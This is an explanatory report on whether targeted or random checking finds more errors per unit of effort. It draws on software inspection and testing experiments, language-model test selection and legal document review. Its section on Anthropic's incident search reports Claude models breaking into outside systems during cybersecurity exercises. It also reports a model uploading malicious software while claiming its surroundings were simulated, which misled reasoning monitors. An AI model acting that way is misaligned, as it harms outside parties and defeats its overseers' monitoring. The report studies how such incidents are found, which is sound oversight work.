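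In *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading*, Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin tested the method on 23 software engineering students in 2001. The students inspected the design of a taxi management system that contained 38 faults. Nearly all were real mistakes from the system's development that the researchers had put back in. Thirteen faults affected functions crucial to users, such as logging in, 14 affected important functions and 11 affected unimportant ones. Eleven students followed ranked use cases and 12 used an 18-item checklist, and they had up to two and three-quarter hours.

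The average student with use cases found 75% more of the most serious faults and 28% more of the middle group than the average student with a checklist. Students with the checklist found 62.5% more of the least important faults, but this could be chance because there were so few faults and readers. Thelin and colleagues suggest that a checklist makes it easier to concentrate on details and harder to examine the abstract issues behind serious faults. The use-case readers found only 21% more faults overall, so counting all faults equally would hide most of the benefit.

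This experiment did measure faults per hour. Use-case readers found faults significantly faster than checklist readers, both overall and for the most serious faults. They began finding faults after 54 minutes on average, compared with 74 for checklist readers, partly because they spent less time preparing.

Again, the hourly rate excludes the work of writing and ranking the use cases. In a later experiment, Thelin, Runeson and colleagues (2004, *Evaluation of usage-based reading*) found that the method works better when someone prepares the use cases in advance than when readers develop them during their individual preparation. Preparing them in advance moves the work from checking to set-up but doesn't remove it, so the method looks most attractive where the use cases already exist for another purpose.

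The experiment used students and a short document, which limits how far the result applies. The researchers found no industrial checklist for this kind of design, so they adapted one from earlier experiments. They ordered its items by significance but did not rank them from the user's point of view, which makes it hard to separate the benefit of the use cases from that of the ranking. On the other hand, the checklist group had practised with its checklist the day before, while the other group had not yet seen its use cases.

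*A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (Thelin, Andersson and colleagues, 2004) confirmed the main result. Thelin and Runeson worked on both the original experiment and this replication, so it was not an independent test, unlike the one that scenario reading failed.

Reviewers of AI answers could borrow the ranking by starting with the answers that would do the most harm if wrong. These aren't necessarily the answers most likely to be wrong. A team that counts errors per hour will put a trigger group with a lift of 4 first, even if most of its mistakes are trivial.

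### Testing with and without a script

In scripted testing, testers write their test cases in advance, each with its inputs and expected result, and then run them. In exploratory testing, they decide what to try next as they learn how the program behaves. Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) compared the two approaches in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, with 24 practitioners and 46 students, half of them using each approach. All 70 tested the same text editor for 90 minutes. It contained 25 planted faults in addition to its existing ones.

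The exploratory testers found 292 defects, about 5.6 per tester per hour, and the scripted testers found 64, about 1.2 per tester per hour. The exploratory testers also did better on difficult defects. Of the defects they found, 35% appeared only with a combination of two or more inputs, compared with 21% for the scripted testers, and 45% were severe or critical, compared with 26%.

However, the scripted testers had to write their test cases within the same 90 minutes, which left them much less time for testing. An earlier experiment by Itkonen and colleagues, described in *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013), avoided this problem. In it, 79 students spent about seven hours on average preparing their scripts, then tested the same editor for 90 minutes with each approach. They found almost as many defects with scripts as without. Itkonen and Mäntylä then repeated the comparison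 with 51 students and no time limit.

| Testers | Time for writing scripts | Defects per tester, exploratory | Defects per tester, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 students, 90-minute sessions | about 7 hours beforehand | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| 70 practitioners and students, 90-minute sessions | within the 90 minutes | 8.34 | 1.83 |
| 51 students, no time limit | about 14 hours beforehand | 5.47 | 6.06 |

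The small differences in the two student experiments could be due to chance. Most of the large gap in Afzal and colleagues' experiment seems to have come from the time spent writing scripts, rather than from any great difference between the defects the two approaches can reach.

Itkonen and Mäntylä also recorded hours, so their results come close to measuring yield. The students found 1.49 defects an hour in exploratory testing. In scripted testing they found 1.32 an hour counting only the time spent running the tests, and 0.33 when the time spent writing the tests is included. The students reported their own hours, and nearly all of them did the scripted testing first.

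Reusing the scripts would not help much. Scripted testing was no faster even without the writing time, so spreading those 14 hours over many sessions would at best make it as fast as unscripted testing. Scripts are still useful when someone needs to repeat an exact test after a change, and Itkonen and Mäntylä note that scripts make testing easier to manage in large organisations.

Exploratory testers choose inputs deliberately rather than at random. Afzal and colleagues told their exploratory testers to try invalid inputs, unusual cases, typical user mistakes and combinations of features. They quote software tester James Whittaker, who says that strategies for exploring rest on "accumulated knowledge about where bugs hide". A tester with that knowledge can use it at once and follow up anything odd, such as a strange result near a size limit, whereas a tester with a finished script has decided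 where to look before seeing how the program behaves.

So the results are encouraging for a targeted audit, but they don't prove that knowledge of likely faults caused the difference, because both groups in Afzal and colleagues' experiment had learned the same techniques for choosing inputs. Practitioners, who averaged about four years of testing experience, did not find significantly more defects than students with either approach. Afzal and colleagues suggest this was because everyone knew text editors about equally well. An experiment to measure the value of knowing where faults are likely would have to give that knowledge to only one group.

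Itkonen and Mäntylä's students spent between 1 and 13 hours on exploratory testing, and the time they spent had practically no correlation with the number of defects they found. In scripted testing, those who spent longer did tend to find more. The slower exploratory testers may have been less skilled, so the result doesn't show that their extra hours were wasted. It is still a reason to track what an open-ended search is finding before extending it.

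False reports also take time to investigate. In the experiment without a time limit, students submitted an average of 1.84 false reports each after exploratory testing and 2.90 after scripted testing. These included duplicates, reports that nobody could understand and reports of defects that didn't exist. Afzal and colleagues found no significant difference in false reports between the two methods.

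### Defects per hour in different programs

Gómez, Cortés-Verdín and Pardo (2017), in *Efficiency of Software Testing Techniques*, measured defects found per hour for three ways of checking a program: reading the code without running it, designing tests from the specification, and designing tests to exercise every branch of the code. Each of the four sessions had 12 to 15 students and used a different small program with six planted defects.

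The differences between techniques were not significant. Averaged across the individual results, testers found about 0.5 defects an hour by reading or by using tests based on the specification, and 0.7 by using tests based on the code. The program had a significant effect, with averages ranging from about 0.2 defects an hour in the hardest to 1.0 in the easiest. In 22 of the 53 results, the tester found no defects.

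An earlier series of experiments, on which Gómez and colleagues modelled theirs, shows that rankings of techniques can be unstable. Among 32 professional programmers, code reading found defects fastest, at 3.3 an hour compared with about 1.8 for each of the other techniques. Among 13 students, it appeared to be the slowest, at 0.6 an hour compared with about 1.2, although that difference was not significant. The professionals' rate also varied with the program, from 1.1 defects an hour in a database program to 3.7 in a small program for handling a data type.

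These figures bear more directly than the reading experiments on where reviewers should spend their time. A tester would have gained more from choosing the program than from choosing the technique. But the testers didn't choose, and the programs weren't selected for having a known trigger. In Gómez and colleagues' experiment, each program also had its own session, so practice or tiredness might explain some of the difference between programs.

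### Different methods find different faults

Two methods that find the same number of errors may find entirely different ones. In *Finding Faults*, Ciupa, Meyer and colleagues compared the faults found by human testers, by users in the field and by an automatic random testing tool. The programs were written in Eiffel, which lets programmers write "contracts", or conditions that a piece of code requires and guarantees. The tool ran the code on random inputs and extreme values, such as the largest possible integer, and reported a failure whenever the code broke a contract or crashed.

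In 39 parts of a widely used library, the tool found 165 faults. Ciupa and colleagues compared them with 28 faults that users had reported over almost three years:

| | Random testing tool | User reports |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the contracts | 62% | 36% |
| Faults in the code itself | 38% | 64% |
| Contract faults involving empty references or extreme integers | about 30% | none |
| Infinite loops | none | 14% |

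The researchers also ran the tool on the parts of the library with user-reported faults. It found only 4 of the 25 reported faults it could process, along with 264 that users had not reported. Many of those may not have been true faults, since 183 of the tool's findings came from operating system signals and problems reading and writing files.

Ciupa and colleagues compared the tool with human testers by giving 13 students two hours to find faults in three pieces of code. The tool found 9 of the 14 faults that the students found, and 2 that no student did. It missed three faults that more than 60% of the students caught. One of these was an infinite loop, which better inputs would not have helped the tool recognise, because it treated any test that ran out of time as inconclusive. A reviewer of AI answers has the same difficulty with errors that don't look like errors, such as a real citation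 that doesn't support the claim.

The comparison counts faults, not reviewer hours, and the samples of students, code and user reports were small. Random testing here also differs from a random spot check because the tool generated inputs that real users might never enter, so its tests did not follow the operational distribution. Field use did follow it, but the reports include only the failures that users noticed and described.

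Even so, the small overlap is a good reason to combine methods. If a targeted audit and a random spot check each find 20 errors, a team should check how many of those errors both found before dropping either method. User complaints may reveal errors that both miss.

### Reviewing code written by AI

No experiments seem to have counted defects per reviewer hour in AI-written code yet. Most recent research compares the code itself. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared code by human developers with code by three language models. The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive than the human code, but it contained more unused elements, leftover debugging code and high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code had more maintainability problems.

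*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports a similar comparison for Python, Java and C. Over 56% of the defects in human-written Python concerned interfaces, the points where parts of a program connect, and the pattern of defects in AI-written code was clearly different. Total defect counts were less informative, because human-written Python had more defects than code from two of the models and fewer than code from the third.

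Reviewers with years of experience checking their colleagues' code may therefore look in the wrong places when they check a model's. Leftover debugging code and security-sensitive functions are plausible triggers to try first. But the defect counts in the 2026 comparison came from automatic code checkers, so the counts don't show how long a person would need to find the same problems. The models compared, which include ChatGPT and Qwen2.5-Coder, are also older than those developers use now, and newer models may make different mistakes.

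*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professionals carried out 72 reviews of Java and Python code, with or without an automatically generated review. The researchers measured the bugs found, the time taken and the reviewers' confidence. The experiment tests whether an automatic review helps a person, not whether people find more errors when they choose which code to review.

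The same paper summarises an earlier experiment by Hanam and colleagues that is closer to targeting. They gave reviewers a tool that analyses which parts of a JavaScript program a change affects. Reviewers with the tool worked quickly and found more bugs. However, only 11 people took part, and the result concerns where to look within a change, not which changes to review.

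## What tests of language models found

A computer can put thousands of questions to a language model and often mark the answers too. Researchers can therefore run the same number of tests with directed and random selection and count the failures each finds, which the inspection experiments did not do. Nearly all of these comparisons measure effort in tests or prompts, not reviewer hours. Most also use benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that may not resemble the operational distribution of any product.

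### Selecting tests by the model's confidence

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared random selection with 12 directed methods on 17 models that classify computer code. The models had three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, spotting security vulnerabilities, and labelling "technical debt" (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). Each method could choose 200 tests.

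The directed methods pick out inputs using signals that a program can compute before anyone knows the right answer. One signal is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, since low-probability answers are often wrong. Another is whether the model's internal representation of an input is close to those of training examples with a different label.

| Task | Failures in 200 random tests | Failures in 200 tests, best directed method | Ratio |
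|---|---|---|---|
| Matching code | 41 | 97 | 2.4 |
| Technical debt | 80 | 126 | 1.6 |
| Vulnerabilities | about 77 | 95 | 1.2 |

The random figure for vulnerabilities follows from the models' average error rate of 38%. High error rates limit how much targeting can help. If 40% of all outputs are wrong, no selection method can have a lift above 2.5.

The directed figures also come from the best of 84 combinations of method and signal, and the best combination differed for each task. A team that has to pick one in advance should expect lower figures. On matching code, one method found 97 failures, while another using the same signal found only 22, about half as many as random selection.

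The method that found the most failures, 97, gave poor estimates of the models' accuracy. Its estimates were typically off by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for random selection. The two methods that estimated accuracy best were off by about 2 points, but they found no more failures than random selection did.

All three tasks have a fixed set of labels. Asgari and colleagues left out models that write code or text, because these signals don't apply directly to long outputs. Also, people who use an assistant through a website usually can't see its probabilities.

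### ProEval

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a method from Google DeepMind, uses other models' results to predict where a new model will fail. It scores each answer 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then gives every question a predicted score, μ, and the uncertainty of that prediction, σ. If earlier models tended to fail two questions together, the new model's failure on one raises the predicted score for the other. When no other model has answered the same questions, ProEval can relate them by the similarity of their text.

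To estimate the failure rate on a benchmark of M questions, ProEval averages the predictions for all of them, including those it has not tested:

(μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_M) / M

It chooses the next question to reduce the uncertainty of this average as much as possible, whether or not the model is likely to fail it. To find failures, it uses a different rule and considers only questions for which

μ + βσ ≥ λ

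where λ is the score that counts as a failure and β sets how much weight to give to uncertainty. With β = 0, these are the questions with at least a 50% predicted chance of failure. ProEval picks the most uncertain of them, which steers it away from near-copies of questions it has already tried.

Huang and colleagues limited each method to 100 tests. One set of questions came from StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, and another from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When ProEval selected from existing questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the StrategyQA tests and 30% of the GSM8K tests, compared with 17.3% and 7% under random selection.

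ProEval can also produce new questions. It gives a second language model some questions that the target will probably fail and prompts it to write a harder one, sometimes on an assigned topic to add variety. GPT-5 failed 18.9% of the StrategyQA-style questions generated this way, compared with 5.1% of those generated without guidance. For maths questions, the figures were 16.8% and 3.2%.

The directed method's advantage nearly disappeared when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the StrategyQA-style questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 33.0% of the directed questions and 30.3% of the unguided ones, and another version of the directed method produced a failure rate of only 26.0%. When GPT-5 wrote the questions, the rates were 43.2% for directed questions and 15.1% for unguided ones. The unguided questions from Gemini 3 Pro were also much more alike, so some of the failures they exposed may have come from the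 same weakness.

These rates depend on answer keys that Gemini 3 Pro wrote. Huang and colleagues worked through 80 generated questions themselves and found eight wrong answers in the key. On five of these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so automatic marking would have counted it as correct. On another, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer with faulty reasoning, and automatic marking would have counted it as wrong. Huang and colleagues conclude that the reported failure rates are too low, and the errors in this small sample are consistent with that.

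### Estimating the average with fewer tests

ProEval's savings are larger for estimation. Huang and colleagues report that it needed between 8 and 65 times fewer tests than competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true failure rate. On several benchmarks it needed only one or two tests. That few tests can provide little information about a model, so nearly all of the estimate came from the results of other models.

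ProEval works only if its source models fail on similar questions. Huang and colleagues found that choosing source models poorly could raise the error by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore gives no estimate when it has fewer than three similar models to learn from.

A team reviewing a month of its own assistant's answers will rarely have other models' graded answers to the same questions. The closest case in the experiments is a benchmark with no results from any model. In that case, the version of ProEval that relies on text similarity beat random sampling on six of nine datasets with a budget of 1% of the questions. It did worse on StrategyQA, with an error of 13.4 points compared with 6.2 for random sampling.

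Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, report a smaller saving. Their method matched the accuracy of uniform random sampling with 22.9% fewer marked answers on average. In the example month, that would cut the 400 checks to about 308 and save roughly nine of the 40 hours, if choosing the answers took no time. Choosing them also takes computing power. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, call this a significant barrier for large models, but they also found ways to choose answers with less computing power.

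### Failures that a few good answers hide

Because a model's answers vary from one try to the next, a prompt that fails on 2% of tries has a 90% chance of passing five tries in a row, but only a 5% chance of passing 150. A team can't practically run 150 tries on every prompt, so Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, looked for a way to predict which prompts with no observed failures should get that many.

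The study tested two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark that covers many categories of risky request. Each prompt got five answers in a first run and 150 in a separate second run.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, first run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, second run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, first run | 771 | 84 |
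| Prompts with at least one failure, second run | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in the first run | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the second run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five tries per prompt gave almost exactly the right average but missed about half of the prompts that could make Qwen fail and nearly three quarters of those that could make Gemma fail.

To predict these hidden failures, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the first run only. It used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning and 35 features of its text, such as length, readability and negation. They split the prompts into five parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other four. They kept prompts with the same intent together so that the classifier could not do well by recognising near-copies of prompts it had trained on. They then ranked the prompts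 with no failures so far and selected the top 10% for 150 tries each.

Follow-up calls to Qwen exposed failures on 201 of the 493 selected prompts, compared with about 79 expected from a random choice of the same size. For Gemma, they exposed failures on 40 of 561, compared with about 21 expected. The selected tenth of prompts contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's.

A simpler rule did almost as well as the classifier. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the clean prompts by their average similarity in meaning to the five most similar prompts that had already failed. This found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random selection for Qwen and 1.7 times as many for Gemma, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 for the classifier. Anyone with a list of past failures could try it. Choosing the longest prompts first was less reliable, doing better than random selection with Gemma but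 worse with Qwen.

Most of the hidden failures were still outside the top 10%, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe. Their results also don't establish that the ranking would work on production traffic. On StrongREJECT, a smaller benchmark of harmful requests, the top 10% contained only 3 of 21 hidden failures when Qwen ran without a safety instruction.

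Some of the hidden failures may also be mistakes by the judge. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and it agreed with a human reader on 80% of a sample of 200. Trying each prompt many times makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a completely safe prompt has about a 14% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 tries. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Gemma, where only 3.8% of the clean prompts later failed, but false alarms could account for more of the 16.0% for Qwen.

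### How re-checking reversed a comparison

Re-checking only the results that look wrong can change which of two systems appears better. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave the same 150 maths problems to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, limiting each answer to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). A program compared the final answers with the reference answers and marked 82.9% of Qwen's and 75.0% of DeepSeek's correct, a gap of 7.89 percentage points.

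Such a program may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. Yang and Hou sent suspected cases to AI judges. DeepSeek moved 6.00 points ahead with one judge's corrections, and was 6.89 points ahead when all three judges on a panel had to agree before an answer counted as correct.

The judges saw 70 of DeepSeek's 300 answers but only 24 of Qwen's 450. The program had marked all of these answers wrong, so re-checking could only raise a score, by at most 23.3 points for DeepSeek and 5.3 for Qwen. If the judges had overturned 75% of the marks they saw in each family, DeepSeek would have gained 17.5 points and Qwen 4, turning DeepSeek's deficit of 7.89 points into a lead of about 5.6.

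Much of this imbalance was unavoidable, because 49 of Qwen's answers reached the length limit without giving a final answer, which left nothing to re-check. Of Qwen's other answers that the program had not marked correct, only four went unchecked, and DeepSeek would still lead by about 6 points if all four were correct. The larger problem is that nobody re-checked the answers the program had marked correct. DeepSeek's lead would disappear if about 21 of its 225 accepted answers were wrong and all of Qwen's accepted answers were right. Yang and Hou attribute the reversal to the selection and the scoring together, and do not treat the corrected figures as the true accuracy.

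Unequal checking can make identical systems score differently. Suppose two assistants each give 1,000 answers, and an automatic scorer rejects 100 from each, half of them by mistake. Re-checking all 100 rejected answers from the first assistant raises its score from 90% to 95%, while re-checking only 30 from the second raises its score to about 91.5%. To compare two systems fairly, reviewers need to check the same share of rejected answers from each, and also a random sample of the accepted ones.

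Of Qwen's 450 maths responses, 50 hit the length limit, and 49 of those had no final answer. A program can find these missing answers without anyone reading the responses. They made up nearly two thirds of all the Qwen responses not marked correct, so a team could fix many failures by checking the limit first. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for DeepSeek, its number of missing answers fell from five to none.

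### Converting the gains into reviewer hours

In the hidden-failure experiment, testing the top 10% of Qwen's clean prompts took 73,950 answers. At ten answers an hour, people would need about 7,400 hours to read them all. The method is practical only if a program checks most of the answers, and reviewers who see only what the program flags will miss any failures it misses. In the comparison with a human reader, GPT-4o-mini caught 76% of the failures.

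For ordinary checks, the break-even formula gives a rough limit on set-up time. Suppose a ranking gives a lift of 2.5 on a team's own answers, close to the figure for Qwen. If directed and random checks take equally long, set-up can take up to 24 of the 40 hours before random checking finds as many errors. If directed checks take twice as long, the limit falls to 8 hours. With a lift of 1.2, as in the vulnerability task, the limit is under 7 hours even when the checks take equally long. Difficult questions probably take longer to check, but none of these comparisons included timings of people checking answers.

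Two older user studies had people look for bugs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which gives testers a list of language abilities to examine, such as handling negation, and templates that turn one idea into many test sentences. Eighteen people with experience in language technology spent up to two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. People who had the list but not the templates found nearly as many bugs as those with both, which suggests that knowing what to test mattered more than producing tests quickly.

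AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg described in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022), has a language model propose new tests based on earlier ones that failed or nearly failed. A person decides which of the new tests are valid. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than existing methods did.

Both results are encouraging for teams that have to repair a system, but they are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than current ones and had more obvious bugs. The testers also invented their inputs, as ProEval does, so the failures they found don't show how often customers encounter a fault. Reviewers checking a past month's answers need to apply the same knowledge to those answers.

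### Anthropic's search for incidents

A search of real records has a different weakness because the searchers may leave out relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model wrote and did, from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

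That trigger group was incomplete because Anthropic's search, done by an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other sources. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

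The four incidents involved seven runs in total, so a random sample of one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of those runs. Targeting made the search possible, but it is hard to say how many incidents it could have missed. Finding all four is a weak test of recall, because a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and the searchers already knew what these four looked like.

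Automated monitors can also all miss the same failure. Anthropic tested a separate set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated, and those statements misled the monitors.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts could reveal signs of internet access that the first scan missed, but only if such misses were common. If people read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts and found no internet access, the rule of three would put the share with missed access below 0.1%, which could still be as many as 470,000 transcripts.

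## What legal document review and court filings show

Lawyers in large lawsuits, like Anthropic's searchers, need to find a few important records among very many. One side sends a request for production, which describes the documents it wants, such as everything about a company's "prepay" transactions. The other side searches its emails and files, and its reviewers mark each document they read as relevant or not.

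Finding relevant documents in legal review is like finding errors in AI output. Recall here is the share of relevant documents found, and often fewer than 1% of documents are relevant. The comparison is inexact because a relevant document usually contains telltale words, while a wrong answer can read just like a right one. Most of the experiments also count documents read rather than reviewer hours.

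Lawyers can badly overestimate what share of the relevant documents they have found. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, lawyers and paralegals wrote keyword searches for 51 requests and kept going until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) reports that the searchers had found about 20% on average. About 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results gave them no sign that they had missed so many others.

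### Three ways to choose the next document

In technology-assisted review, a program learns from the documents that reviewers have already marked and scores the rest by how likely they are to be relevant. In 2014 the computer scientist Gordon Cormack and the lawyer Maura Grossman compared three ways of choosing which documents people read (*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*).

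With continuous active learning, reviewers read the highest-scoring documents next, the program updates its scores after every 1,000 documents, and reviewers continue until they have found enough relevant documents. With simple active learning, reviewers train the program on the documents it is least certain about, then stop training and work down the final ranking. With simple passive learning, they train it on a random sample before working down the ranking. That sample is used only for training, so none of the three methods is a random spot check.

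Cormack and Grossman tried each method on eight tasks. Four came from a 2009 research competition and used a collection of 723,537 documents. The other four came from real legal matters, with between about 294,000 and 1.1 million documents each. The two active methods started with 1,000 documents that matched a keyword search. A simulated reviewer gave each document the same mark a real reviewer had given it earlier, including mistaken marks.

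The table shows how many documents reviewers had to read, including those used for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones. For the last two methods, the figures assume the amount of training that turned out best, which real reviewers could not know in advance.

| Task | Share of documents relevant | Highest-scoring first | Least certain first | Random training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
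| 202 | 1.31% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| A | 0.36% | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| B | 1.52% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| C | 0.48% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| D | 3.92% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

When the program was trained on random documents, reviewers had to read about 1.8 to 16.5 times as many documents as when they read the highest-scoring ones first. The gap was larger without hindsight. On task A, reviewers who trained the program on 8,000 random documents would have had to read 204,000 in total.

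For the same effort, random training finds far fewer relevant documents early on. On tasks 201 and 203, reviewers who read the highest-scoring documents first had reached 75% recall after 6,000 documents. Reviewers planning to train on 8,000 random documents would still have been reading their sample, and 6,000 random documents contain on average only 0.8% of the relevant ones. On task B, the figures after 8,000 documents are 75% and about 2%. The gap narrows once reviewers start reading the ranked documents, and on task C random training was nearly competitive by the end.

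Starting with the least certain documents did almost as well as starting with the highest-scoring ones, but only if training stopped at the right time. On task 201, reviewers had to review 7,000 documents in total if they trained on 5,000, and 237,000 if they trained on 2,000.

A purely random review would do far worse than any of these methods. To find 75% of the relevant documents in task A, reviewers would have to read about 75% of the collection, or about 840,000 documents. When they read the highest-scoring documents first, they needed to read only 11,000, of which about 27% were relevant. That is a lift of roughly 75, compared with 2.4 for the best directed method in the tests of code-classifying models.

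Teams checking AI output should not expect a lift of that size. It was possible only because relevant documents were so rare. Cormack and Grossman expect the advantage over random training to shrink when more than 10% of documents are relevant, though they had no such collection to test. Relevant documents also tend to resemble one another, so finding one helps the program find others. Wrong answers sometimes resemble one another too, but when Broadwater and Broadwater chose prompts similar to past failures, they found only about twice as many hidden failures as random selection did.

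### People against the program

Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, examined whether skilled searchers could beat a continuous active learning program at equal effort. In a 2016 competition with 34 topics, an automatic version of the program ran against two teams whose members could search however they liked. The organisers measured recall, the share of relevant documents found, once each entrant had submitted as many documents as there were relevant ones. The program's recall was 71%, and the teams' were 67% and 51%.

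The team that scored 67% had read an average of more than a hundred documents per topic before submitting any. On one topic, its members read 83 documents and submitted only the 38 they thought relevant, 33 of which were relevant. When Grossman and colleagues gave the other entrants the same allowance for earlier reading, the program's recall rose to 79% and the other team's to 61%, while the first team's stayed at 67%. Leaving out the earlier reading had made the first team look better by comparison, just as leaving out set-up time does for a targeted audit.

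The team disputed the official relevance judgements. By the team's own judgements, the program scored 74% and the team 73%. Grossman and Cormack had also developed the method they were assessing. The result is still good evidence that a simple automatic ranking can match experienced searchers, but weaker evidence that it beats them.

### The dispute over random training

Lawyers choose keywords that match what they expect to find. A program trained only on the results may keep finding similar documents and never show reviewers a kind nobody had thought of. Supporters of training on randomly chosen documents made this argument, and Cormack and Grossman quote their concern that examples chosen in other ways are "less than representative of the entire population of relevant documents".

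Cormack and Grossman reply that random samples can also miss types of relevant documents. They imagine a collection of 1,000,000 emails, 10,000 of them relevant, and 100,000 spreadsheets, 1,000 of them relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about 100 spreadsheets, with about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them is relevant. The program might then learn to ignore spreadsheets. A lawyer who suspects that some spreadsheets are relevant can search for one.

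Their results also show that a review can find most of the relevant documents even if the keywords it starts from miss many of them. In task C, the keywords matched only 26% of the relevant documents, yet reviewers who started from those results reached 75% recall after 4,000 documents. In tasks 201, 207 and A, the keywords matched between 44% and 55%. In all four tasks, the program must have led reviewers to many relevant documents that the lawyers' keywords had missed.

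Starting continuous active learning with 1,000 random documents instead of keyword results usually made little difference. On seven of the tasks, it added at most 4,000 documents to the review. But on task 203, the random sample contained only two relevant documents, too few for the program to learn from, and reviewers would have had to read 637,000 documents to reach 75% recall.

A review can have high overall recall and still miss an entire category. In the spreadsheet example, reviewers who found every relevant email but no relevant spreadsheets would have 91% recall. In *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) tested for this problem by simulating reviews of topics with several facets. They found that continuous active learning efficiently reached high recall on each facet as well as on the whole topic.

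That weakens the objection considerably, although the evidence comes from the method's own developers, and a simulation can only measure recall for categories that someone has identified. e-Discovery Team's *Latest Grossman and Cormack Study Proves Folly of Using Random Search* agrees that random training is inferior, but raises the concern that reading only the top of the ranking can make reviewers miss new types of relevant document. The approach it describes therefore adds documents from the middle of the ranking and a few random ones, especially at the start. A team that looks for AI errors by their resemblance to past errors could also miss new types, and may want to reserve some hours for random checks.

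### Cost per relevant document in an Irish lawsuit

Unlike the simulations, *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, recorded how long people spent reviewing. The study compared two tools during an Irish lawsuit over the accounting that preceded a major insurance company's failure, with about US$1 billion at stake. Ten experienced barristers, paid at commercial rates, searched 169,000 documents for ten topics.

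One tool used continuous active learning and always showed the highest-scoring documents next. The other, from a leading document-review company, filled 70% of its queue with the highest-scoring documents, 20% with documents from the middle of the ranking and 10% with random ones. The barristers reviewed each topic with both tools, starting with the first tool on half the topics and the second on the other half. They aimed to stop when fewer than 5% of documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200, but some reviews ended early because the case settled.

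The table covers the six topics for which O’Halloran and colleagues calculated recall for both tools.

| Topic | Recall, continuous active learning | Recall, company's tool | Cost per relevant document, continuous active learning | Cost per relevant document, company's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 65% | €3.37 | €5.67 |
| 3 | 87% | 69% | €2.93 | €4.81 |
| 4 | 56% | 54% | €8.15 | €11.34 |
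| 5 | 78% | 24% | €5.49 | €20.15 |
| 7 | 59% | 42% | €3.91 | €10.84 |
| 9 | 93% | 55% | €3.81 | €8.08 |

On topic 9, the barristers read about 4,400 documents with one tool and 4,700 with the other, so the recall figures reflect similar effort. Across all ten topics, the average cost per relevant document was €3.84 with continuous active learning and €8.73 with the company's tool.

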